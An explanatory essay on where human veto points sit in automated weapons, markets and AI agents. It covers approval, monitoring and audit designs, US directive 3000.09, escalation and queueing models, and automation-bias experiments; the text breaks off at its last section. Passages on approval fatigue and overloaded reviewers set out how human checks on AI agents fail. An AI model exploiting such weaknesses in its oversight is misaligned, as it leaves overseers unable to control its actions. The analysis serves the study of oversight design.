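# Human veto points and the speed of escalation in mixed human–AI systems

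## The question and the three basic designs

A human veto point is a place in a process where a named person can stop a machine's action or have it undone. Armed forces and stock exchanges both use them because machines acting for rival parties can respond to one another faster than anyone can follow. Designers have to choose whether the person approves an action before the machine takes it, watches the machine act and can stop it, or reviews the record afterwards. That choice may change how fast a conflict or a market fall grows and how much of the damage can be reversed. Few studies have compared escalation with the human check at different points, so much of what people believe on this subject is inference from neighbouring fields.

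The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that US Navy warships have carried since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. It can search, track and fire by itself in its automatic setting, while in its manual setting it tracks the target but holds fire until a crew member gives the order. If a missile approaches five metres above the waves, the curve of the earth hides it from a search radar twenty metres up until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile would reach the ship in roughly 90 seconds and be within the gun's range of about a kilometre and a half for only the last five. A supersonic missile at 850 metres a second would arrive in about half a minute. These are round figures from simple geometry, and a real crew would lose part of the time to noticing and identifying the missile.

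Under an **approval design**, the machine acts only after a human says yes. The system picks up the track, calculates that it is heading for the ship and puts a request on an officer's screen. If the officer says yes before the track comes within range, the gun fires. If the officer hesitates, is busy with another track or takes this one for a friendly helicopter, the gun does not fire, and if the track is a missile, it hits the ship.

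Under a **monitoring design**, the machine acts unless a watching human stops it. The officer sees the same track on the same screen, but now has to press a key to prevent the shot. Whether the officer can do so in time depends on the intervention window, which is the time between the machine's decision becoming visible and its effect becoming irreversible. This window can differ greatly between two monitoring designs that are described in the same words. The officer has well over a minute to object if the screen shows the planned shot as soon as the missile clears the horizon, but if it shows the shot only when the missile comes within range, the officer has a few seconds at best, hardly enough to read the label on the track.

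Under an **audit design**, the machine acts freely and humans review its actions afterwards. The gun fires, and officers later check the recordings to decide whether it should have fired. They can change the settings before the next engagement, and their government can apologise or pay compensation, but nobody can undo the shots already fired.

The gun, the radar and the officer are the same in all three designs, which differ in what happens if the officer does nothing. Under approval the gun doesn't fire, under monitoring it does, and under audit it fires without anyone having had a chance to stop it. Which design is safest depends on what the radar track turns out to be. An officer who does nothing lets a missile through under approval, or lets the gun shoot down an airliner under monitoring. A wargame at Stanford gave its players a similar choice about a ship's defence system.

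### Escalation, its speed, and what can be undone

Escalation means a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, or a series of harmful moves in a system such as a market, where each move prompts the next. A single shot in self-defence may not escalate a conflict, but the concern is that the other side will reply and each reply will prompt another. The definition includes markets because they can crash without anyone attacking them. One program sells because the price has fallen, the sale lowers the price further, and another program sells in response.

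The best-known model of escalation between states is the ladder that the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described in *On Escalation* (1965). It has 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis", in which the parties talk as if there were a crisis without quite meaning it, to "spasm" war, in which they fire everything they have. A show of force is rung 5, harassing acts of violence are rung 8, and nuclear weapons are first used at rung 15. Six thresholds divide the rungs into groups. Kahn thought these firebreaks mattered more than the single steps because both sides can recognise them without any agreement. A state can climb by doing more of the same thing, by spreading the fight to a new area, or by opening a second crisis somewhere else. Kahn did not claim that states have to climb in order, and they can skip rungs, stop, or come back down.

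Escalation speed is the number of steps up in severity per unit of time. If two navies go from a show of force to harassing violence in six hours, they have climbed three rungs of Kahn's escalation ladder, or half a rung an hour. That figure is somewhat misleading because the rungs have an order but no fixed spacing. The step from conventional to nuclear war is not the same size as the step from a gesture to a solemn declaration. A more reliable measure is the time a crisis takes to reach an event that everyone can identify, such as the first shot or the first death. Speed is easier to measure in markets, where per cent per minute is a rate with fixed units. A measured effect on a market fall therefore doesn't convert into rungs per hour, however similar the two processes look.

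A human check can slow escalation in two separate ways, by taking time or by refusing an action. Neither is a measure of reversibility, which is how fully and how quickly an action's effects can be cancelled, and with what losses. A ship can switch off its jamming in a second and leave few lasting effects. A financial exchange can cancel a mistaken trade if it acts quickly, though somebody usually loses money. A navy that shoots down a drone can replace it, but may not be able to restore the other side's belief that the shootdown was an accident. If it shoots down a crewed aircraft, it cannot replace the crew. Faster escalation is not always harder to reverse, since a fast exchange of jamming may do less lasting harm than a slow exchange of torpedoes.

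### Four senses of "where"

When a government or company promises human control over a machine, it usually settles only one of four questions about the human's position.

The obvious difference between the three designs is when the human can intervene. Approval happens before the action, monitoring during it and audit after it. Monitoring a single action only helps if the action lasts long enough to interrupt. A human can stop a gun partway through several seconds of firing, but a trade that executes in a millisecond is too fast to interrupt, so monitoring has to cover the whole run of trades.

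A designer also has to choose how often a human checks the system, which could be at every step or only above some threshold of severity. The ship's captain might let the gun fire by itself at anything small, fast and low, and keep for a human the decision on anything that could have people aboard. This saves the officer's attention for the cases that need it, but the machine then has to sort the tracks into the two groups, and if it puts an airliner in the wrong group, the human never gets to decide. Thresholds can also miss escalation, because each step can stay below the limit while the total goes far above it.

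The check can also come at different points in the reasoning. An officer may check the facts (is this track a missile?), the recommendation (is firing the best response?) or the final order (fire now). An officer who controls only the final order, and sees only the machine's summary, can refuse the shot but has little information on which to base a refusal. If the officer checks only the facts, they may catch a crucial error but have no say in how the ship responds when the identification is correct.

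Escalation takes at least two parties, and one or both may have a human check. A navy that requires human approval for every shot slows only its own side of the exchange. The other navy's machines continue at their own pace, and its commanders may not know that a human on the opposing side is deliberating.

There are three options for when a human check happens, two for thresholds, three for what is checked and two for sides, which makes 36 possible arrangements before combining several checks in one system. Two people can therefore agree that there should be "a human in the loop" and still have quite different designs in mind.

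### Older names for the same designs

Engineers were already classifying these designs in 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT, writing about remote-controlled undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down and then suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the human approves. At level 6 it tells the human what it has chosen in time for the human to stop it. At level 7 it does the whole job and always reports what it did. At level 8 it reports only if the human asks, at level 9 only if the computer decides the human should know, and at level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

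Aviation researchers used two terms for cockpit automation. Under management by consent, the automation may not act until the pilot agrees. Under management by exception, it acts unless the pilot objects. Newspapers and parliaments picked up the phrases about loops instead. Bonnie Docherty's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied those phrases to weapons. A human in the loop has to command the use of force, a human on the loop can override it, and a human out of the loop has no input.

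| Design | If the human does nothing | Sheridan and Verplank | Aviation term | Loop phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The machine does not act | Level 5 | Management by consent | In the loop |
| Monitoring | The machine acts | Level 6 | Management by exception | On the loop |
| Audit | The machine has already acted | Level 7, or 8 if reviewers ask | No settled term | Out of the loop, plus a review |

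The three designs match these categories only loosely in places. Level 6 describes a veto before the action starts, while many monitoring designs also let the human stop an action already under way. Audit is the worst match, because it needs a record that the machine cannot edit and a reviewer who can act on it. "Out of the loop" also covers machines whose work nobody ever reviews, and level 7 guarantees a report but gives nobody the power to undo anything. At level 9, where the computer chooses what to disclose, the quality of the audit depends on whatever separate log exists.

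### What US policy requires

Perhaps the best-known official rule on the subject is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central requirement is that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This does not promise that a human will approve each shot, though people often read it that way. The directive's glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it, and the directive sets out how such a weapon gets permission. One variety, the operator-supervised weapon, is a monitoring design, in which operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The semi-autonomous weapon is the closest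 to an approval design because it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Even then, one selection can cover a whole flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, though not a general class, such as every tank of a given model.

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this in cases of urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed ships and other platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks" (attacks that come too fast, or too many at once) do not need that review, as long as they target objects and not people. The directive therefore exempts the warship's gun when it is in automatic mode with an officer watching, even though this is the case in which the officer has the least time to intervene.

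People exercise judgment mostly beforehand, when they design the weapon, test it, write the rules for it and decide to switch it on. The Department of Defense also requires that a weapon finish its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must either stop or go back to the operator. This is a form of pre-delegation, meaning permission given in advance to act under stated conditions without asking again. Operators must have clear procedures for turning functions on and off, and the technology must be auditable. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, which leaves a large gap where exchanges at machine speed are concerned.

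In a 2018 paper, the US government called the word "appropriate" flexible and said that the right level of human judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. This position has some merit, since a rule strict enough for a bomber would leave the warship unable to defend itself. But the flexibility makes it hard for outsiders to tell when someone has broken the rule. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new directive had kept the ambiguous wording of the old one, and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects the common mistake of thinking that US policy prohibits lethal autonomous weapons.

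Officials sometimes add to the confusion. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive defines and provides for weapons that engage targets without further operator input, so the statement is true only if "in the loop" includes the person who switched the system on.

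On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle. No update seems to have been published by early December 2026, so the 2023 version is still the one to use. The memorandum gives some indication of the update's direction. It calls for faster adoption of AI and for "controllable" systems, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Monitoring and audit would both satisfy that definition, which doesn't require approval before each action.

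Congress has been working on its own version. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Liang reports that the bill would also spell out some of what this involves: supervision by human operators, a means of intervening or ending an engagement, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. These too are the parts of a monitoring design with an audit trail. The House committee's bill is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, whatever level of human judgment a commander might think appropriate.

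## How a human check changes the speed of an exchange

A small model helps to separate the delay that a human check adds from the refusals it produces. Two navies take turns, and each move is one step up in severity. There are N steps between the first move and the top, which might be the sinking of a warship. A machine needs m seconds to answer the other side's last move. At G of the N steps a human also has to approve the answer, which takes another h seconds. If the humans approve everything, the time to the top is

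T = Nm + Gh

If every request has the same chance a of approval, and no decision affects another, the chance of reaching the top is

P = a^G

which is a multiplied by itself G times. Delay postpones the worst outcome and refusal makes it less likely.

Let N be 10, m be 2 and h be 300 seconds. These numbers are illustrative, although five minutes fits the "few minutes" of human deliberation that *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) contrasts with the split-second reactions of autonomous weapons.

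### Delay

With no human check, the ten steps take 20 seconds. If one navy requires approval for its five steps, the exchange takes 1,520 seconds, or about 25 minutes. If both navies do, it takes 3,020 seconds, or about 50 minutes, and the speed of the machines hardly matters, because doubling it would save only ten seconds.

A single five-minute check at step 7 brings the total to 320 seconds, sixteen times as long as with no check, but the first six steps still take only 12 seconds. If a patrol boat sinks at step 5, the officer's check comes too late to help its crew. The average of 32 seconds a step is misleading because the exchange runs at full speed except for one pause.

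Delay also does little good unless somebody uses the time. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon, as the biologist Michael Eisen recounted in the AI Incident Database's *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's. Some hours later, the other set its own at 1.270589 times that. Together the two rules raised the price by about 27 per cent a day. At that rate, a $135 book would reach $23.7 million in about 51 days. Any employee of either shop had hours to interrupt each step, but neither shop had made anyone responsible for checking the prices. The day after the peak, one seller's price was down to $106.23.

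Altmann and Sauer recall that during the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems several times reported nuclear attacks that were not happening, once because someone had fed training tapes into the system and once because of sunlight on clouds. Ballistic missiles would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and bombers several hours. People used that time to check again and found the mistake. So the approval rate a probably depends on h. An officer with five minutes can telephone another radar station, while five seconds is only long enough to decide whether to believe the screen.

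### Refusal and shared mistakes

If each officer approves 95 per cent of requests, 95 per cent of runs reach the top with one check, 77 per cent with five and 60 per cent with ten. The single check at step 7 would have to refuse 40 per cent of the requests that reach it to stop as many runs as ten checks.

That calculation depends heavily on the decisions being independent, and in a crisis they may not be. If a faulty radar shows friendly aircraft as attackers and all the officers see its output, the reason to believe it at step 1 still applies at step 2, and by step 3 the other side's replies look like confirmation. If every approval rests on the same false picture, and it convinces the officers 95 per cent of the time, about 95 per cent of runs reach the top whether there is one check or ten, although the ten approvals still take 50 minutes.

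Engineers who study human error in nuclear power stations have a standard way of handling the cases in between. Their method, THERP (the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), starts from the chance k that a person would get a step wrong on its own. If the step before it went wrong, the chance becomes

d + (1 − d)k

where d is the degree of dependence between the two steps. The handbook offers five values of d: zero, 5 per cent, 14.3 per cent, 50 per cent and 100 per cent. If every approval in the naval example is a mistake, so that k is 0.95, the share of runs that get past ten checks is about 60, 61, 64, 76 or 95 per cent respectively. Slight dependence does little harm, and most of the lost protection goes between the middle value and the highest.

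Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, report that the handbook gave no documented basis for its five values for d, yet engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. They made a first attempt at estimating d from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Across eight pairs of steps, the estimates ran from 20 to 100 per cent, all above the handbook's middle value. The data are thin, with 12 to 16 runs for each pair and only one or two in which both steps failed. Every pair on the list had at least one such double failure, which probably pushes the estimates up. Student operators in a simulator also differ from officers in a crisis. Still, these results don't support treating ten approvals from the same screen as ten separate chances to catch a mistake. Adding a second officer with a different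 sensor would probably give more protection than adding nine who use the same sensor as the first.

### Monitoring, with and without a hold

Under a monitoring design, the machine never waits for approval, so G is zero and a run that nobody stops still takes 20 seconds. To stop a run, the human watching must notice and decide before it ends. Suppose the time this takes follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 seconds, so the chance of acting in the next second is the same however long the human has been watching. The chance of stopping the run within t seconds is then 1 − e^(−t/30), which is about 49 per cent for t = 20.

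The exponential curve overstates the human's chance of stopping the run in the first few seconds. It gives a 6 per cent chance of a stop within two seconds, which hardly anyone could manage. If everyone needs at least ten seconds to read the screen, and the mean response time is still 30 seconds, the chance of stopping a 20-second run falls to 39 per cent.

With a built-in hold, each machine shows its planned action and then waits 60 seconds before taking it, whether or not anyone is watching. The run takes 620 seconds, and the watcher's chance of missing all of it drops to about one in a billion. No real watcher is that reliable, and the figure mostly results from applying a mathematical curve to such a long period. The chance of an objection before the first action is more informative, and it rises from 6 per cent to 87 per cent. The hold causes a fifth of the delay that ten approvals do,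 and it gives a human who is paying attention a good chance of stopping the exchange before either machine has acted.

In published measurements, operator delays have averaged more than 30 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission, and split the time a drone spent waiting for its operator into three parts. On average, a drone waited 35 seconds while the operator finished with another drone, 81.5 seconds while the operator worked out what to do and told it, and 264 seconds when the operator had not realised that anything was wrong. The standard deviation of this last delay was 240 seconds, close to the mean, as in an exponential distribution.

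If the model uses 264 seconds instead of 30, the watcher stops only 7 per cent of the 20-second runs. With the hold, the watcher stops 90 per cent of runs at some point but only 21 per cent before the first action. These figures are pessimistic because the 264 seconds cover lapses of attention and leave out problems that operators spotted at once. The 264 seconds may also be a total for a session, since Cummings and Mitchell write of accumulated waiting, and in that case single lapses were shorter.

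In one version of their simulation, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Even then, lapses of attention cut the estimated number of drones one person could manage by 36 per cent, compared with up to 67 per cent in the other versions. The comparison is rough because only three people tested each version.

So far the watcher has objected to every run noticed in time, while the approving officers have refused only one request in twenty, which biases the comparison in favour of monitoring. The last column of the table instead assumes that a false picture convinces all the humans, the watcher and the officers alike, in 95 per cent of runs, and that they object as soon as they can in the other 5 per cent.

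| Arrangement | Time to the top if nobody stops it | Chance of reaching the top | Chance if a false picture convinces everyone in 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| Approval at step 7 only | 320 seconds | 95% | 95% |
| Approval of one side's five steps | 1,520 seconds | 77% | 95% |
| Approval of all ten steps | 3,020 seconds | 60% | 95% |
| Monitoring, mean of 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 51% | 98% |
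| Monitoring with a 60-second hold | 620 seconds | Almost 0% | 95% |

A hold gives the human time, but on its own it doesn't correct the radar.

### Opponents who do not wait their turn

In the model, one navy's approvals slow down both sides because the other navy waits for a response before it moves again. A real opponent may not wait. If its machines act every two seconds, they can take 150 actions while an officer considers one request, and they can climb all ten steps on their own in 20 seconds. This gap in speed may give either side a reason to strike first.

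Altmann and Sauer describe how swarms of autonomous drones could escalate a crisis. Two opposing swarms are close together during a severe political crisis, and each has software that must react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second or risk losing the swarm. One side's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and counter-attacks, and the other side's software responds. Neither government can test this interaction beforehand, because it would need the opponent's software. Both also lose the chance that governments had in the Cold War to double-check a warning. Altmann and Sauer add that this mechanism requires both sides to have such weapons.

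This argument rests on plausibility. Its main evidence is two market cases, the textbook sold on Amazon and the stock market crash of May 2010. In markets, an authority can halt both sides at once, which nobody can do between states. But the turn-taking assumption is weak if one side can act again before the other has answered, regardless of the details of swarms.

Automation may also give people more time. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that forces which react at machine speed have an edge over human-controlled ones, but that automated data processing could also replace a leader's fear of the worst with nearly up-to-date information about the other side's forces. In the model, suppose an officer spends four of the five minutes establishing the facts. If software does that part in one minute, the navy can either answer in two minutes or give the officer four minutes to think. The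 second option keeps the full five-minute delay and probably improves the officer's decisions about when to refuse.

### When delay makes things worse

There is an older mathematical tradition in which slow reactions are themselves a danger. Lewis Richardson, who studied the causes of the two world wars, described an arms race with two equations. Each country arms faster the more its rival has, and slows down the more it already has itself, because arms are expensive. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, study a version in which both reactions come after a lag τ. In its simplest form, the first country's arms x and the second country's arms y obey

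dx/dt = f·y(t − τ) − r·x(t − τ) + g

and the same equation with x and y exchanged. Here f is the strength of fear, r the strength of restraint and g a constant hostility. With no lag, the two countries settle at a steady level of arms whenever r is greater than f. With a lag, they settle only if it is shorter than a threshold, which for two identical countries works out as

τ = π / (2(r + f))

If r is 1 and f is 0.5 per year, the threshold is a little over a year. If the delay is longer, each country reacts to a situation that no longer exists. It keeps arming after its rival has stopped, then cuts back too late, and overshoots each time by a larger amount. Faria and Martynyuk also show that an earlier analysis had put the threshold three times too high. They conclude that delaying decisions can make an arms race worse even when both countries want peace.

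Whether this is an objection to human checks depends on where the lag falls. In these equations a country is as slow to restrain itself as it is to answer its rival. If it restrains itself at once and is slow only in answering, so that the middle term is −r·x(t), the steady level is stable for any lag, provided r is greater than f. If f is greater than r, the arms race grows without limit with or without a lag, though a lag in answering slows that growth. The lesson for a navy is to require human approval to escalate but never to de-escalate, because requiring an officer to approve a ceasefire as well as a torpedo launch could prolong the fight.

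Nobody has fitted Richardson's model to a crisis between machines. He had in mind arms budgets that change over years, and his equations don't represent a chain of command or refusals.

### Queues of requests

In the model, every request gets the officer's full attention after exactly five minutes. Requests from a single exchange cannot pile up, since each step waits for the one before. But if the same officer is covering several exchanges at once, the requests form a queue.

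In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random at an average rate λ and one person completes them at an average rate μ. The average time from a request's arrival to its completion is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

An officer who needs five minutes for each decision can make 12 an hour. At six requests an hour, the average request takes ten minutes, including the wait. At nine an hour it takes 20 minutes, and at 11 an hour it takes a full hour. At 12 or more the queue grows without limit. The delays grow because the officer, who still spends five minutes on each decision, has less spare time to absorb a cluster of requests, and at 11 an hour has almost none.

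In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler (2025) applied this formula at NASA to a remote pilot who makes the radio calls for a fleet of air taxis. They took the length of a call, about 14 seconds, from recordings of pilots in a simulator, and simulated a thousand half-hour shifts for each fleet size. With four aircraft, the pilot was busy 28 per cent of the time and a call took 20 seconds including the wait. With 12 aircraft, the pilot was busy 80 per cent of the time and a call took 70 seconds. Tripling the fleet increased the wait almost tenfold, from 6 seconds to 56. Earlier research they cite found that operators perform worse once they are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. The simulation let the pilot switch between calls instantly, so real waits would be longer.

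*Queue & AI* (2026) explains that AI assistance can reduce the average human time per task and still lengthen the average wait, because checking the AI's work takes attention away from other tasks. The wait also depends on how much task times vary. Suppose three requests a minute reach an officer at random and each takes ten seconds. The average wait before the officer starts on a request is five seconds. If AI summaries cut nine requests in ten to one second each, but the tenth is muddled and takes 80 seconds, the average task time falls to 8.9 seconds and the average wait rises to 29 seconds.

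A queue has opposite effects under approval and monitoring. Under approval, the machine waits for an answer before acting. This slows escalation, but if the request is to shoot down a missile 90 seconds away, a ten-minute wait has the same effect as a refusal. Under monitoring, the machine keeps acting while the officer is busy elsewhere, so a delay lets the action go ahead. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents, therefore limits the human's response time according to how long the action remains reversible.

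Load can change the approval rate too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. If fatigue raises the approval rate from 95 to 99 per cent, the share of runs that pass ten independent checks rises from 60 to 90 per cent. If the tired officer also decides in 30 seconds instead of 300, the ten steps take 320 seconds instead of 3,020. Overload can therefore remove most of the delay and most of the refusals, even though ten approvals are still formally required.

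*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes limiting the load per reviewer. When requests exceed the limit, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The organisation should also insert requests it knows to be bad, to measure how often reviewers approve them under real conditions. The limit is sensible for a company that controls all the agents involved, but a navy can slow only its own machines and cannot pause an opponent's missiles while it brings in more reviewers.

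### Humans who escalate

The humans in the model can only approve or refuse a machine's proposal. A real officer may also be able to change it or ask for more.

In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues asked six pairs of people to take turns pressing on each other's finger with exactly the force they had just felt. The force rose in every pair, by an average of 38 per cent a turn over eight turns. A follow-up experiment showed that people feel a force as about half as strong when they produce it themselves, so they press too hard when they try to match a force. A machine with an accurate sensor would have returned the same force every time, so in that setting adding a human would have created the escalation.

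The result may not carry over to officers at a console, which is more like the joystick used in the follow-up. When people set the force with that joystick and a motor did the pressing, they matched it much more accurately. Retaliation between people doesn't always escalate either. In *Both partners’ negative emotion drives aggression during couples’ conflict*, partners chose the strength of the blasts they gave each other over many rounds. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the levels showed no rise over time, although partners matched each other closely and each blast tended to resemble the one before.

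In the model, even occasional larger steps by officers would make escalation faster and more likely to reach a high step. Suppose one navy's machines move first and climb one step at a time, while the officers on the other side climb two steps whenever they approve. The exchange reaches step 10 after seven moves, only three of which need approval. It takes 914 seconds and 86 per cent of runs reach that step, compared with 1,520 seconds and 77 per cent when both sides climb one step at a time.

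Kahn's ladder already allowed for skipped rungs, which are also a reason not to take N too literally. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, adds that the two sides can be on different rungs and that AI may create new rungs and shortcuts. He is particularly concerned with inadvertent escalation, in which one side takes a step that it considers harmless but the other considers serious. For example, an officer asked to approve jamming a radar might see it as a minor step that does no lasting damage, even though the other side relies on that radar to warn it of nuclear attack. The officer would probably approve the request quickly, so the check would add little delay and almost no chance of refusal at the most dangerous step of the exchange.

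## Approval before each action

An approval design looks like the safest of the three because nothing happens until a person says yes. The case for it assumes that the person has time to consider each request, has some evidence about it that does not come from the machine, uses that time and evidence to refuse bad proposals and approve good ones, and still does so at the fiftieth request of a shift. If people approve good and bad proposals alike, approval delays an exchange but never stops it. Psychologists have tested parts of this case since the 1990s, first on students and pilots in simulated cockpits. More recent tests have used military cadets and software testers.

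### Time to decide

In the missile example, the officer has at most 90 seconds. That may be enough to check one radar track if a second sensor is available, but not enough for six.

Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, argue that officers in a high-intensity war will usually have too little time, because sensors and autonomous weapons will produce decisions faster than people can make them and people will be unable to slow the pace. They expect officers to improvise. An officer can approve many recommendations at once, accept them without proper scrutiny, or change the system's settings without permission so that fewer requests arrive. They point out that when officers approve recommendations in bulk, the armed forces may still describe a human as in the loop, although in practice the human is monitoring the system.

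This forecast comes without measurements from a war, but programmers already do some of what it describes. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a user's computer, and in its manual mode it asks permission before running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off altogether. These users faced no incoming missile, yet they replaced approval with pre-delegation, presumably because they disliked the interruptions.

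### Evidence that does not come from the machine

An officer who sees only the machine's summary has little basis for refusing. A second, reliable instrument could address this, but it helped much less than one would hope when Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick provided one in *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999).

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched gauges for readings in the red zone, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced when they needed to respond and how. The researchers told this half that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and the map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

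According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). Psychologists call these misses errors of omission. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six (65 per cent). Only one student made none of these errors of commission, and 23 per cent made all six.

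An error of commission is the closest laboratory equivalent of an officer approving a bad proposal. Errors of omission also matter when a human must approve each action, because the officer can approve or reject only what the machine proposes. If the software does not recognise a missile, no request appears on the screen.

The students followed the aid against instruments they knew to be infallible, even though they guessed, on average, that it was right only about 82 per cent of the time. The true figure was 94 per cent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The average score makes the combination of human and machine look effective, although it failed most often in the few cases where the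 human check was supposed to matter.

The students had several things to do at once and nothing serious at stake, so the 65 per cent figure does not predict how naval officers would behave. But expertise did not protect pilots in a similar test. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning display falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that leaving the engine running would be safer.

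Mosier, Skitka and Heers, who also studied airline pilots in a simulator, found that pilots tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that were absent. An officer who testifies that the radar picture confirmed the machine's request may therefore be sincerely mistaken.

### Who follows bad advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an enemy's. They then usually received advice, which might be wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer.

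Horowitz and Kahn found that how much people relied on the AI depended on their combined knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI. People with the least background were slightly averse to AI advice, while those with a little relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, a person's general trust in AI and the adviser's stated competence.

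If the curve also describes how one person changes over time, a short introductory course on AI could turn a sceptical officer into an over-reliant one. The survey cannot confirm this because it compared different people at a single moment. It also included few experts, as only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered its questions on AI knowledge correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They invited 529 cadets in May 2025, and 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny bonus on their course mark. The comparison group was the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

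Both groups did the same task. A guide showed how the two sides' aircraft differed in wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. Each person practised on five aircraft with feedback and then judged ten more, with either ten or seven seconds for each. After each answer, the person usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right. They measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, because in some of the harder ones the picture completely hid one of the three features, so nobody could check the advice.

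Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials (20 of 516), compared with 9.0 per cent for the public (143 of 1,592). These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates adjusted for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex. The rate was 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3), so the cadets were less than half as prone to automation bias. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public did so at about the same rate for both.

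The result is encouraging, but it is unclear how much of it comes from military training. In practice, the cadets were correct 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, which is close to guessing on a question with two answers. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five aircraft give only a rough measure of skill. The two surveys were also three years apart, and many people first used an AI chatbot during that time. The study measured only errors of commission, and its volunteers had nothing at stake.

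Even the public's 18 per cent is far below the 65 per cent in Skitka's experiment. This may be partly because of when the advice arrived. The people identifying aircraft had already committed to an answer, so they had to change their minds to go wrong. The students at the simulator saw the instruction first and only had to go along with it. On most approval screens, as in the simulator, the officer sees the machine's recommendation before forming an opinion.

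### Refusing good proposals

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure. An officer who distrusts the machine rejects sound proposals or delays them by rechecking what is already clear, and an incoming missile can get through as a result.

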